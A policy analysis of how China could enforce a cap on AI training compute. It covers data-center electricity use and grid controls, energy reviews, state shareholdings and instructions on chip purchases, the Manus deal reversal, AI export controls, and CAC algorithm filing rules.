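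## Energy limits and power supply as means of control

A company that puts new chips into an old building may avoid planning review, but it still needs electricity. State-owned grid companies supply most of it, and officials can refuse it, ration it or change its price. The usefulness of these powers for enforcing a compute cap would depend on how much electricity a forbidden training run needs and how quickly officials could act.

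### How much power a large training run uses

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the size at which European regulators presume systemic risk, would need about 32,000 chips if it lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. This assumes each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 percent of an H100's rating, and so contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts and use about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over the 90 days.

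The energy depends on the size of the run and the efficiency of the chips, but not on the schedule:

energy = total FLOP × power per chip ÷ useful FLOP per second per chip

A developer willing to wait could use half as many chips for 180 days. The site would then draw only 22.5 megawatts, but the run would still use 97 gigawatt-hours.

Chinese chips generally need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. Wccftech, a technology news site, quotes a Financial Times report that they are 30 to 50 percent less power-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited by AIgazine, found a larger gap, with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system using 2.5 times as much energy per unit of compute as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72.

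| Efficiency of the chips | Load over 90 days | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 45 MW | 97 GWh |
| 30 percent less work per watt | 64 MW | 139 GWh |
| 50 percent less work per watt | 90 MW | 194 GWh |
| 2.5 times the energy per FLOP | 113 MW | 243 GWh |

The figure in the last row is probably too high for a run on Huawei's system, because the GB200 is newer and more efficient than the chip in the example. Still, a developer without access to Nvidia's chips would need a noticeably larger power supply, which would make the site easier to find.

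None of these runs would stand out at the national level, so officials would have to look at individual sites. China's data centers used about 193,000 GWh in 2025, and the 97 GWh run would have been about 0.05 percent of that. The National Energy Administration expects computing to add more than 100,000 GWh of demand every year from 2026 to 2030, according to China Policy's *new measures extend renewable consumption targets beyond electricity* (2026). The run is less than a thousandth of one year's growth.

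### Who decides, and how fast

Most of the state's powers over electricity work slowly or only affect new sites.

| Instrument | Who decides | When it acts | How fast it can bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy review | Provinces for most large sites, the NDRC for the very largest | Before construction, with some checks later | Weeks for a new project, often months for a running site |
| Energy and carbon limits | Central government sets targets, provinces divide them up | Before and after | Usually over a year, but within days if officials ration power |
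| Efficiency limits | NDRC and MIIT set them, local officials inspect | Mostly before | Months or longer |
| Renewable-power quotas | NDRC and National Energy Administration | Mostly after | More than a year |
| Grid connection | Grid companies and local power authorities | Before and after | Months for a new site, minutes to disconnect one |
| Direct wind and solar supply | Provincial energy departments | Mostly before | Months |
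| Prices | NDRC and local governments | After | From the next bill |

Energy review gives officials the most control over new sites. Under the national rule, which took effect in September 2025, a company may not start building until its project passes this review, according to LexisNexis China's *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation* (2025). The project's annual energy use determines who reviews it. Climate Cooperation China's *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects* puts the threshold for NDRC review at 500,000 metric tons of coal equivalent a year and the threshold for provincial review at 10,000. One ton is about 8,140 kilowatt-hours, so provincial review starts at roughly 9 megawatts of continuous use.

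The site in the example would use about 48,000 tons in a full year. A province would review it, and the NDRC probably would not. On the same conversion, a site would have to draw about 465 megawatts to reach the NDRC's threshold. If officials instead counted the coal burned to generate the electricity, about 190 megawatts would be enough.

Inner Mongolia's 2025 review rules set short deadlines. Outside evaluators have seven working days to assess an application, and the reviewing agency has twelve to decide, with ten more for a complicated project. Officials consider efficiency, emissions and energy-saving measures. As in Shanghai, none of the criteria would exclude a forbidden training run.

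The rules cover some new chips in old buildings, because they apply to expansions and technical upgrades as well as new construction. Under neighboring Shaanxi's review rules, a project that consists only of buying equipment counts as started when the equipment has arrived and installation begins. Inner Mongolia exempts projects below 1,000 tons a year from separate review. For upgrades that keep the same main equipment and processes, it counts only the added energy. The threshold is equivalent to slightly less than a megawatt, enough for about 660 chips. A company could not lawfully split a 32,000-chip project into pieces of that size, because the rules forbid splitting projects to avoid review.

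Energy review is much weaker once a site is running. If a site in Inner Mongolia uses over 10 percent more energy in a year than approved, officials set a deadline for correcting the excess and can punish a company that misses it. A 90-day training run could end before the annual figure existed. If the site never passed review, officials can act sooner by ordering it to stop operating. But China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* (2025) notes that supervision during and after construction has been a problem. In December 2025, Beijing's planning commission checked two data-center projects online for compliance with energy review and found no violations. Checks like these are not designed to find an unapproved training run, though they might catch an unapproved building.

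Projects involving state secrets are also exempt. In Inner Mongolia they need no separate review and do not have to file the energy declaration that other exempt projects must submit. This exemption would suit a state-backed violation very well, though it would not help a company acting against Beijing's wishes.

### Regional limits and the rationing of 2021

Energy and carbon limits apply to whole regions and give local officials a reason to restrain large users. China is moving from limits on energy use to limits on carbon emissions, and during the current Five-Year Plan the main target is emissions per unit of economic output. Cities pass the targets down, and the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *上海市2026年碳达峰碳中和及节能减排重点工作安排* (2026) provides for district carbon targets, carbon budgets and an early-warning system. Inner Mongolia can stop accepting review applications from a city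 that falls badly behind. However, the shift to carbon limits is likely to make these controls less useful for restraining AI computing, because a data center that runs on wind and solar power uses a lot of energy but adds little to a region's emissions.

In September 2021, officials showed how quickly they could cut electricity to large users. Authorities in about 20 provinces rationed power because coal was short and several provinces were rushing to meet their energy targets. Factories reduced their hours or closed for days at short notice, and some households in the northeast also lost power. Within weeks, the central government was pressing mines to produce more coal and allowing coal-fired power stations to charge more.

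Officials can evidently cut power within days when they have to. The speed of the reversal suggests they will not keep it off for long if the economic damage spreads. But the comparison with AI is imperfect, since closing a few training sites would cost much less than closing factories across 20 provinces.

### Efficiency rules and renewable quotas

Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A site with no losses and no cooling would score 1. The 2024 special action plan for data centers set a maximum PUE of 1.25 for new large sites by the end of 2025 and 1.2 for projects at the hubs. At 1.2, a 45-megawatt site would deliver 37.5 megawatts to its computers. Officials apply the limits mainly during energy review, but some cities also inspect operating sites. Shanghai, for example, checks data centers with more than 800 standard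 racks against its energy limits, according to the city's 2025 inspection notice.

These rules could close an old, wasteful site, but a modern training cluster with good cooling should have little trouble meeting them. A minimum standard for computing work per unit of energy might matter more. Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-center operators, reports that the NDRC and other bodies are responsible for setting one, along with other efficiency standards beyond PUE. If officials applied it strictly, it would be hardest on the Chinese chips that they want companies to buy.

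New data centers at the hubs are also supposed to get at least 80 percent of their electricity from renewable sources. In 2025, regulators only monitored compliance and did not assess it, according to the NDRC's notice on that year's quotas. Even the computing park at Zhongwei, an established showcase site, fell short that year, with just over 65 percent of its power coming from renewable sources, according to Huanqiu.

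An order that took effect in August 2026 gives regulators more power over companies in key industries that miss their targets. In GMT8 Press' *National Energy Administration* (2026), officials explain that such a company has three months to buy green certificates, each representing a megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. If it still falls short, officials can summon it for talks, issue a public notice and put the failure on its credit record. Certificates from early 2026 cost only 7.76 yuan each, according to Enviliance, a regulatory consultancy. To cover 80 percent of the 97 GWh run, a developer would need about 78,000 certificates, costing about 600,000 yuan in total.

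### Connecting a site and cutting it off

The quickest way to stop a training run is to disconnect the site from its power supply, which takes minutes once somebody with authority gives the order. But developers regularly save their progress during training, so a company could resume the run elsewhere unless officials also secured the saved files.

Power connection requests can give officials early warning of large AI training runs. In Shanghai, power companies send local authorities a monthly list of industrial firms that have asked about or applied for more than 500 kilovolt-amperes of new supply, roughly half a megawatt. Under the city's 2025 notice on power connections, officials contact each firm to find out what it wants the electricity for. The system is meant to speed up connections. If it also covers data centers, officials would learn of a 45-megawatt request long before training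 started, but they would still rely on the company's own description of its plans.

A data center with its own wind or solar plant is harder to cut off. The central government's 2025 notice on direct green power allows a plant to supply a single user over a dedicated line. If the site is also connected to the grid, it must get at least 30 percent of its electricity from its own plant. A 45-megawatt site disconnected from the grid could therefore still have 13.5 megawatts on average, although the supply would vary with the weather.

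Grid operators may be able to control such a site remotely. The notice requires grid-connected projects to join the operators' load-management or dispatch systems and to make their equipment measurable and controllable. But operators must normally follow the schedule the project has chosen, except in emergencies that threaten the public power system. Beijing would have to change the rules before operators could use the connection to enforce an AI limit.

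An off-grid site, which the rules also permit, has no connection to the public grid. Inner Mongolia's 2026 rules on direct supply require such a site to be able to run entirely on its own. A grid company could not disconnect it or meter its electricity use, so officials would have to shut it down in person. The site would still be hard to hide. If solar panels produce 18 percent of their rated output on average, a 45-megawatt site would need about 250 megawatts of panels, half the size of the solar station at Zhongwei, as well as batteries for the night. The project must also be part of the province's energy plans.

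Coal and gas plants on industrial sites need less space and can run at night. Some Chinese factories already have them, and an AI cluster beside one could draw power without using the public grid. A government plan from May 2026 also proposes exploring nuclear and hydrogen power for computing sites, according to GMT8 Press' *Four departments* (2026). The state closely supervises nuclear plants, so one would give a company little protection from Beijing, but it could give a state-backed project a reliable supply that few people outside the government could monitor.

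### Prices and the discount for Chinese chips

Higher prices would do little to stop a valuable training run. At an assumed 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the 97 GWh run costs about 39 million yuan. The Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *2026年上海市电力直接交易年度工作方案* (2025) requires some users, including those the government has designated as energy-intensive, to pay 1.5 times the grid company's price if they stay out of the electricity market without good reason. A similar penalty would add about 19 million yuan to the cost of the run, compared with the 10 billion the company stood to gain in the earlier example of deterrence.

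Electricity prices have more influence over companies that sell ordinary computing services. Dagong, a Chinese credit-rating agency, cites an estimate that electricity makes up 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, which exclude chip purchases. The 2024 action plan called for studying higher prices for inefficient data centers and for ending local governments' price breaks for energy-intensive industries.

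In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that some local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for large data centers that used domestic chips (Semafor, *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills*, 2025). The discounts followed Beijing's ban on certain Nvidia chips, which had left companies such as Alibaba and Tencent with less efficient hardware and higher bills. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered the discounts, and data centers that still used Nvidia's advanced chips did not qualify, according to investingLive (2025).

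The chip ban explains the discounts more directly than weak demand for data centers does, because it accounts for the exclusion of Nvidia users. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* treats the discounts as a sign of weak demand, and they may well have helped to fill empty sites. Officials made the price of electricity depend on which chips a data center used, and they presumably needed some way to check. To support a compute cap, they could attach other conditions in the same way, such as regular reports on large training runs. A company that valued its model more than the discount could give up the discount.

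### Using computing to absorb surplus power

In June 2026, the government published an energy plan that includes computing in its planning of electricity demand. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, notes that the previous plan referred to building data centers efficiently, while the new one refers to "computing power" and calls for connecting it directly to clean energy. In Ma's view, Beijing wants data centers in the west to use wind and solar power that would otherwise go to waste. The May action plan similarly aims to make the supply of clean energy to AI facilities much more secure by 2030, Xinhua reports.

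China has a growing surplus of wind and solar power to absorb. It used 94.3 percent of its available wind power in 2025, down from 95.9 percent in 2024, and national solar utilization fell from 96.8 to 94.8 percent, according to Dagong. In March 2025, solar utilization was below 90 percent in six provinces, including the hub regions of Inner Mongolia and Gansu.

This policy gives officials reasons not to switch a data center off. Provinces have quotas for absorbing renewable electricity, and a site that runs at full power all year helps to meet them. If the 45-megawatt site closed for a year, its province would lose 394 GWh of demand. With no other customer, a connected solar plant would have to waste most of its electricity, because the 2025 notice generally limits such plants to selling 20 percent of their output to the grid and bans sales altogether where the local spot market does not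 operate continuously. A governor who enforced a cap could therefore expect complaints from both the power company and the AI company.

The central government has also pressured reviewers to approve projects. In its 2024 action plan, it told local authorities to speed up energy reviews for nationally important AI sites and guarantee their power supply. These sites are probably among the most capable of breaking a cap.

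The same policy could eventually make computing easier to slow down. Training does not have to happen at a particular hour, so developers could do more of it when the wind is strong and less when power is scarce. China Securities Journal (2026) reports that most clusters still run at a fixed load, and that the market arrangements for paying them to adjust are incomplete. If that changes, companies and grid operators will have practice in reducing a cluster's power on request. But companies would have much more reason to resist a request to stop a training run for good than a request to reduce power for an hour to balance the grid.

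### What electricity use can reveal

Besides exposing undeclared sites, electricity records can rule out some violations. A site that draws 10 megawatts for 90 days uses 21.6 GWh, enough for at most 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the efficiency in the example. Officials could be confident that the site had not completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time if they knew it had no more efficient chips and no other source of power.

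High electricity use would not prove that a site had trained a very large model. A site that uses 97 GWh may have trained one very large model or several small ones, or spent the whole period answering customers' questions. Customer demand usually rises and falls during the day, while a training run tends to draw steady power for weeks, so the pattern of use offers a clue. But an operator can fill quiet hours with other work, and bulk jobs such as processing documents can be as steady as training. Inspectors who look for cryptocurrency mining in data centers can identify it by the specialized machines alone, but the presence of AI chips does not show what they are used for.

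Large mixed-use sites are particularly difficult. On a campus with approval for 500 megawatts, the run in the example would account for 9 percent of the load. Even if the run added to the campus's other electricity use, the total could stay within Inner Mongolia's 10 percent margin. If the developer reassigned chips that had been serving customers, the total might not change at all. A factory with its own power plant raises the same problem, and since May 2026 several users have also been able to share a direct wind or solar supply. Separate meters would show how much electricity each user took, but officials would need the AI company's computing records or somebody inside the company to learn what it did with its share.

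## State shareholdings and instructions to companies

Officials could find out what an AI company does with its electricity by asking somebody who works there. The state has people inside many Chinese technology companies through ownership, investment or the Communist Party. It also gives instructions to companies in which it owns no stake, and in 2025 and 2026 those instructions had more visible effects on AI than its shareholdings did.

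### What shares and Party committees allow the state to do

Full ownership gives the state the most power. China Mobile's parent group belongs to the central government and holds roughly 70 percent of the listed company. Under China's Company Law, the agency that holds the state's shares in a wholly state-owned company has the powers of a shareholders' meeting and chooses most of the directors. The Party leadership picks the top executives of the largest groups. If Beijing wanted China Mobile to turn away a data center customer, it could tell the managers to do so and replace any who refused. A carrier could also cut a private data center's outside network links, but this would not stop a training run at a single site if the training data were already there.

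State investment funds usually own minority stakes, and their rights depend on the size of the stake and the contract. A shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block a merger or a change to the company's articles. Smaller investors often negotiate a board seat or a veto over particular decisions. The best-known fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund, which owns part of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. The fund's third phase, founded in 2024, has 344 billion yuan in capital.

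Local governments invest in AI companies too. In March 2025, the model developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included funds owned by the city of Hangzhou. In June, Reuters reported that Biren, which designs AI chips, had raised about 1.5 billion yuan, mainly from state-linked investors. Among cloud companies, the state's largest presence is through the telecom carriers. A director whom a city's fund appoints to a developer's board might well hear about a large training run, since boards tend to discuss spending on that scale. But the city profits when the developer does well, so its director has a reason not to report the run.

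A special-management share, or golden share, is typically a stake of about 1 percent that carries rights far beyond its size. In 2021, a company partly owned by a fund under China's internet regulator, the CAC, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and received one of three board seats. Weibo, a social media company with a similar arrangement, told American investors in its annual report that the state shareholder could appoint a director and veto certain content decisions. These rights are meant for controlling news and video. They probably would not help the state stop a training run, because the stake is in one subsidiary and the group can put its chips in another.

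The Party can set up a committee in a private company without owning any shares. Party rules call for an organization wherever at least three Party members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the necessary conditions. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the committee's formal job is to promote Party policy and see that the company obeys the law, and it cannot legally overrule the board. Its members may still be influential, as Zhang Fuping, the secretary of ByteDance's Party committee, was also the company's editor-in-chief. Such a committee gives Beijing a way to pass on instructions and perhaps to hear about violations, but its members' salaries and careers depend on the company they would be reporting.

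### Instructions on buying Nvidia chips

In September 2025, the CAC told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed this workstation chip, which can also run AI, to comply with American export rules. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips. The CAC did not publish the order, which went further than officials' earlier guidance on the H20, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

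The companies seem to have complied within days. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* says they told their suppliers to stop all work on the chip after hearing from the CAC. Two months later, Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's data-center chip sales to China had been "essentially nil" in its third quarter. This evidence is useful because it comes from the seller rather than from Chinese officials. But American restrictions also held down sales, so Beijing's instructions explain only part of the drop.

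The H200 is a better test of Beijing's influence because Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell it. Chinese customs blocked the chip in January 2026, when buyers had reportedly ordered about two million (The Next Web, *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*). Later that month, Beijing approved purchases of more than 400,000 by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (TRT World, *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy*, 2026). When the US Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese buyers in May, Nvidia still had not shipped any. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the Chinese government had not let companies buy them.

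Officials then began to ration H200s. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) describes a system in which companies had to say how many they needed and why. The total allowed might be less than 200,000, while a single data center can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, together around 1 percent of the number Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered. Nvidia had another 500,000 in stock, mainly for Chinese customers, and Goel (2026) attributes the delay in deliveries to Beijing's restrictions.

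Nvidia does not expect its sales in China to recover soon. It assumed no data-center computing revenue from the country in its August forecast and, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), made the same assumption in November. Small shipments could still occur.

Companies followed an unpublished instruction and canceled orders for the RTX Pro 6000D that they had wanted. The government did not need buyers' cooperation to block the H200, because customs officers could hold the chips at the border. A cap on training compute would depend much more on companies' willingness to obey, since they already have the chips they would need to break it.

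Rationing would not enforce a cap by itself either. An H200 does AI arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so 10,000 of them would be enough for the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example. The requirement to explain each purchase might be more useful than the small quotas, because it gives officials a list of large buyers and their stated plans. Officials would still have to check whether the buyers had told the truth.

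### Foreign chips in state-funded data centers

Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Sites less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. It was unclear whether the guidance applied nationwide.

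There is less evidence of compliance with this guidance than with the purchase bans. Reuters reported that developers had suspended some projects before construction began, including one in a northwestern province that was to use Nvidia chips. This suggests that at least some local governments took the guidance seriously. It does not show how many sites removed chips they had already installed, or how long they took.

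The state has a strong bargaining position in these cases because it is paying for the project. A builder that depends on public money may give up its preferred chips to keep the money. A company that builds a data center with its own money does not face that choice, and this group includes several of the developers most likely to exceed a compute cap.

### The order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus

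The Manus case involved a formal legal order. Manus is an AI agent, a program that browses the internet and carries out other tasks for its users. The start-up behind it, Butterfly Effect, began in China but moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced that December that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that on its face the deal took place outside China, between an American buyer and a Singaporean company.

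China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus on January 8, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*). On April 27, an office under the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it (Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal*, 2026). The public statement was one line long (Crellin, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, 2026).

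The order relied on 2021 rules that let officials review foreign investments for threats to national security. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that reviewers consider where a company's technology, staff and data come from, as well as where it is registered. They can order the parties to undo the deal, and companies that refuse may face consequences such as damaged credit records.

Those penalties seem mild for a company as large as Meta, so it and Manus probably had other reasons to comply. Chinese authorities had also been investigating whether Manus had broken export control laws. They have since required more researchers and executives at private AI companies to get permission before traveling abroad, according to InternetUA's *Meta має намір розірвати угоду з Manus на 2 мільярди доларів* (2026). A government that can prosecute founders or stop them from traveling has considerable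 influence over their companies, wherever those companies are registered.

Meta and Manus separated in stages. Within about six weeks of the order, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). Meta employees could no longer use Manus for internal projects. *Meta faces $2 billion buyback as China orders reversal* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the start-up's original investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the acquisition, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called the reversal of such a prominent international deal rare.

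The Manus case is the best-documented example of compliance with a Chinese order on AI. Much of the evidence comes from outside the Chinese government, including notices to users and reports about an American company's internal systems. But outsiders can confirm a change of ownership much more easily than they can find out what Meta's engineers learned about Manus while they had access. Similarly, officials who enforced a compute cap only after a model had been trained would find it hard to track copies of it.

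The process was also slow compared with AI training. More than 100 days passed between the announcement of the assessment and the order, enough time for a company to complete a 90-day training run. Officials enforcing a cap would therefore need to set the rule in advance and have the authority to suspend a run while they investigated.

### Talks about overseas access to advanced models

In mid-2026, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that NDRC officials also attended. The discussions covered both closed models and open ones, which users can download and run themselves. Officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as national security offenses and of restricting who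 could fund AI start-ups. The report relied on unnamed sources, who said any limits might apply only to future models. Officials had not yet ordered the companies to do anything.

On October 16, the commerce ministry followed with a narrower proposal for export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already in the public domain would also be exempt. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) adds that the proposal covers chip design and large computing clusters.

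Exporters had to begin registering certain transfers immediately, although public consultation on the proposal ran until mid-November. Six days later, a social media account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This registration is separate from the one the CAC requires for AI services offered to the Chinese public. If the account is right, the two developers complied quickly but gave up very little, since foreigners were already using their models and registration allowed them to expand that business.

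The published proposal is milder than some of the ideas officials had discussed with the companies. It is not clear whether the companies persuaded officials to soften it, but the exemptions protect the easiest way to sell AI services abroad. Officials could similarly set a compute cap above anything a Chinese company could afford. Developers would then comply without having to limit their computing.

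### Control over the supply of chips

Domestic production gives Beijing a promising way to limit new computing capacity because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. SMIC makes most of China's advanced AI chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that officials had begun intervening in the distribution of SMIC's output to give Huawei priority. The Straits Times links to a report that DeepSeek is developing its own chip, so more companies may design chips, but they would still compete for space in a few factories.

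To help enforce a cap, officials could require these factories to record each large buyer and refuse to supply companies that broke the rules. This would be much easier than monitoring every data center, but it would mainly affect future capacity, since a factory cannot recall chips that customers have already installed. Owners can also resell or rent out old chips, so the records would become less accurate over time.

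Foreign chips are harder to control:

| Source of chips | Whom Beijing could instruct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese factories | A few designers and manufacturers | Factories lose control of chips after selling them |
| Legal imports | Customs and a small group of large buyers | Buyers may not use the chips as they said they would |
| Smuggling | Customs, and any buyers it can identify | Buyers have reasons to hide the chips |
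| Data centers in Hong Kong | Mainland customers directly, local authorities indirectly | Mainland planners and grid companies do not run the local system |
| Rented capacity abroad | Chinese customers | A foreign company owns and operates the machines |

To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing told companies to keep H200s outside the mainland, which made part of this problem worse. Regulators let companies use the chips in Hong Kong, and The Next Web explains that engineers on the mainland can operate them remotely. Goel reports that regulators also allowed small batches into the mainland, so it is unclear how many chips went to each place. The location matters for a compute cap because chips in Hong Kong get their electricity from private local companies and are not subject to the mainland's energy reviews. Beijing could still put pressure on ByteDance or the Hong Kong government, but it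 would lose the more routine controls it has on the mainland.

American rules cover some of the computing capacity that Beijing cannot easily control. Since May 2026, the United States has explicitly required licenses for exports to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia has told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider could meet this condition and still rent a very large cluster to one Chinese developer. If the two governments agreed on a cap, they could close more of this gap by sharing information about such customers than either could alone.

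They would also have to deal with purchases that existing controls failed to prevent. Procurement records show that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The records do not establish whether Beijing approved the purchase. If Beijing did, China's controls may have worked as intended even though the American ones failed.

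### Would companies obey an order that slowed Chinese AI?

One objection to using these cases as evidence is that the orders served goals Beijing already had. Restrictions on Nvidia protected Chinese chipmakers and reduced a perceived security risk. The Manus order kept a leading AI company out of American ownership, and Zhou thinks Beijing probably acted partly because it was concerned about strengthening a competitor. The proposed export controls would help keep valuable technology in China. A cap on training compute would instead restrain the companies Beijing is counting on to catch up with the United States.

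The objection is persuasive about the leadership's willingness to accept a limit, but less so about companies' obedience. Alibaba and ByteDance did not benefit from having fewer chips. Chinese labs were short of computing power, and their purchase orders show how much they wanted Nvidia's hardware. Manus had to give up a $2 billion sale. Companies evidently follow some government instructions that hurt their business, which supports the view that Beijing could enforce an AI limit against a few large, visible firms. The cases are much weaker evidence about small developers, or about violations inside a data center that outsiders cannot see.

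Beijing's retreat on the H200, allowing limited imports in response to a chip shortage, suggests how its priorities might change under pressure. MERICS, a German research institute, sees signs that domestic chips alone cannot supply the computing China's AI ambitions require. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) described the change as temporary relief for a training bottleneck, with self-sufficiency still the goal. A cap would deliberately create such a bottleneck, and companies would have good reason to ask for similar relief.

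Still, the retreat was slow and small. Beijing tolerated a shortage for months when it could have let in hundreds of thousands of chips, so it does not always choose the fastest AI development. It has also been willing to hurt a national champion. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. That decision served the leadership's interest in controlling financial risk and a powerful private company. Beijing would need a comparably strong motive to limit AI, such as fear of losing control of the technology.

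A compute cap would have fewer supporters in Chinese industry than restrictions on Nvidia's sales. When officials restrict Nvidia's sales, Huawei gains customers and has an incentive to report companies that cheat. Under a cap, Huawei could lose sales along with Nvidia. A developer's competitors might report its violations, but only if they were obeying the cap themselves.

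## Filing of algorithms and registration of AI services

Beijing would need fewer tips from competitors if AI companies had to report large training runs themselves. They already tell the internet regulator, CAC, a good deal about their models. But they don't have to report until they offer a service to the public, and by then the training run is over.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

CAC and three other agencies wrote China's first binding rules on the algorithms that apps use to recommend news, videos and products. The rules took effect in March 2022 and require a provider to file its algorithm if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", roughly meaning it can influence what many people think or do. The provider has 10 working days after launch to submit the type of algorithm, its uses and a self-assessment. The regulator then has 30 working days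 to issue a filing number, and the only ground for refusal in the rules is incomplete paperwork.

In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, extended the filing requirement to services that generate or alter text, images, voices and video. Jernite and colleagues note that the rules also cover companies that supply the technology for others' services.

The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023 and are still the core of the system. Article 17 requires both a security assessment and algorithm filing, again for services that can influence public opinion (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, English translation in AGORA). An April 2023 draft would have required an assessment from every provider serving the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final text also directs the state to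 be "tolerant and cautious" in managing these services.

Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It provides for support for AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not require developers to report training. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan. This is a large sum for a small app developer, but only 0.1 percent of the 10 billion yuan at stake in the earlier example of an illegal training run.

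Rules on chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026, according to Merits & Tree, a Chinese law firm. Whether any of these rules applies to a model does not depend on how capable the model is or how much compute was used to train it.

The October 2026 proposal on AI exports comes closer to a rule on frontier models. A commerce ministry spokesperson said it would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. Officials would then be regulating some AI by what it can do. Exporters who register under the ministry's announcement (商务部, 2026) state who will receive the technology, what it is for and how much they expect to earn. The main items listed in the announcement do not include compute, and a company that trains a model without transferring it abroad has nothing to register.

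### How one model reaches the public

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained the 400-billion-parameter model from the first section and wants to release it as a chatbot. It has not had to file anything so far. It now applies through its local cyberspace office, and CAC completes the filing at the national level, according to CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

According to Jernite and colleagues, the company has to disclose the model's size, architecture and "core logic". It also documents where the training data came from, shows that the sources are legal, explains how it removed harmful material and gives the ratio of domestic to international data. Finally, it tests the model on a standard set of sensitive prompts to check that the answers fit "Socialist Core Values" and do not threaten national security or social stability.

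A 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee indicates the pass mark. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The questions test for objectionable content, so a model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

If CAC refuses the filing, the company cannot lawfully open the chatbot to the public, but it can change its filters or training data and apply again. The interim measures set no deadline for a decision and list no grounds for refusal, so officials can easily delay a product they dislike. The measures do not require the company to delete the rejected model or stop using it in-house.

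If the filing succeeds, the company must display the model's name and filing number. Another company that builds an app on the filed model, for example through a programming interface, only has to register the app with its local cyberspace office. CAC therefore keeps separate counts of filings and registrations:

| | Services with a national filing | Apps with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
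| Added in 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| Added from January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |
| Total on October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

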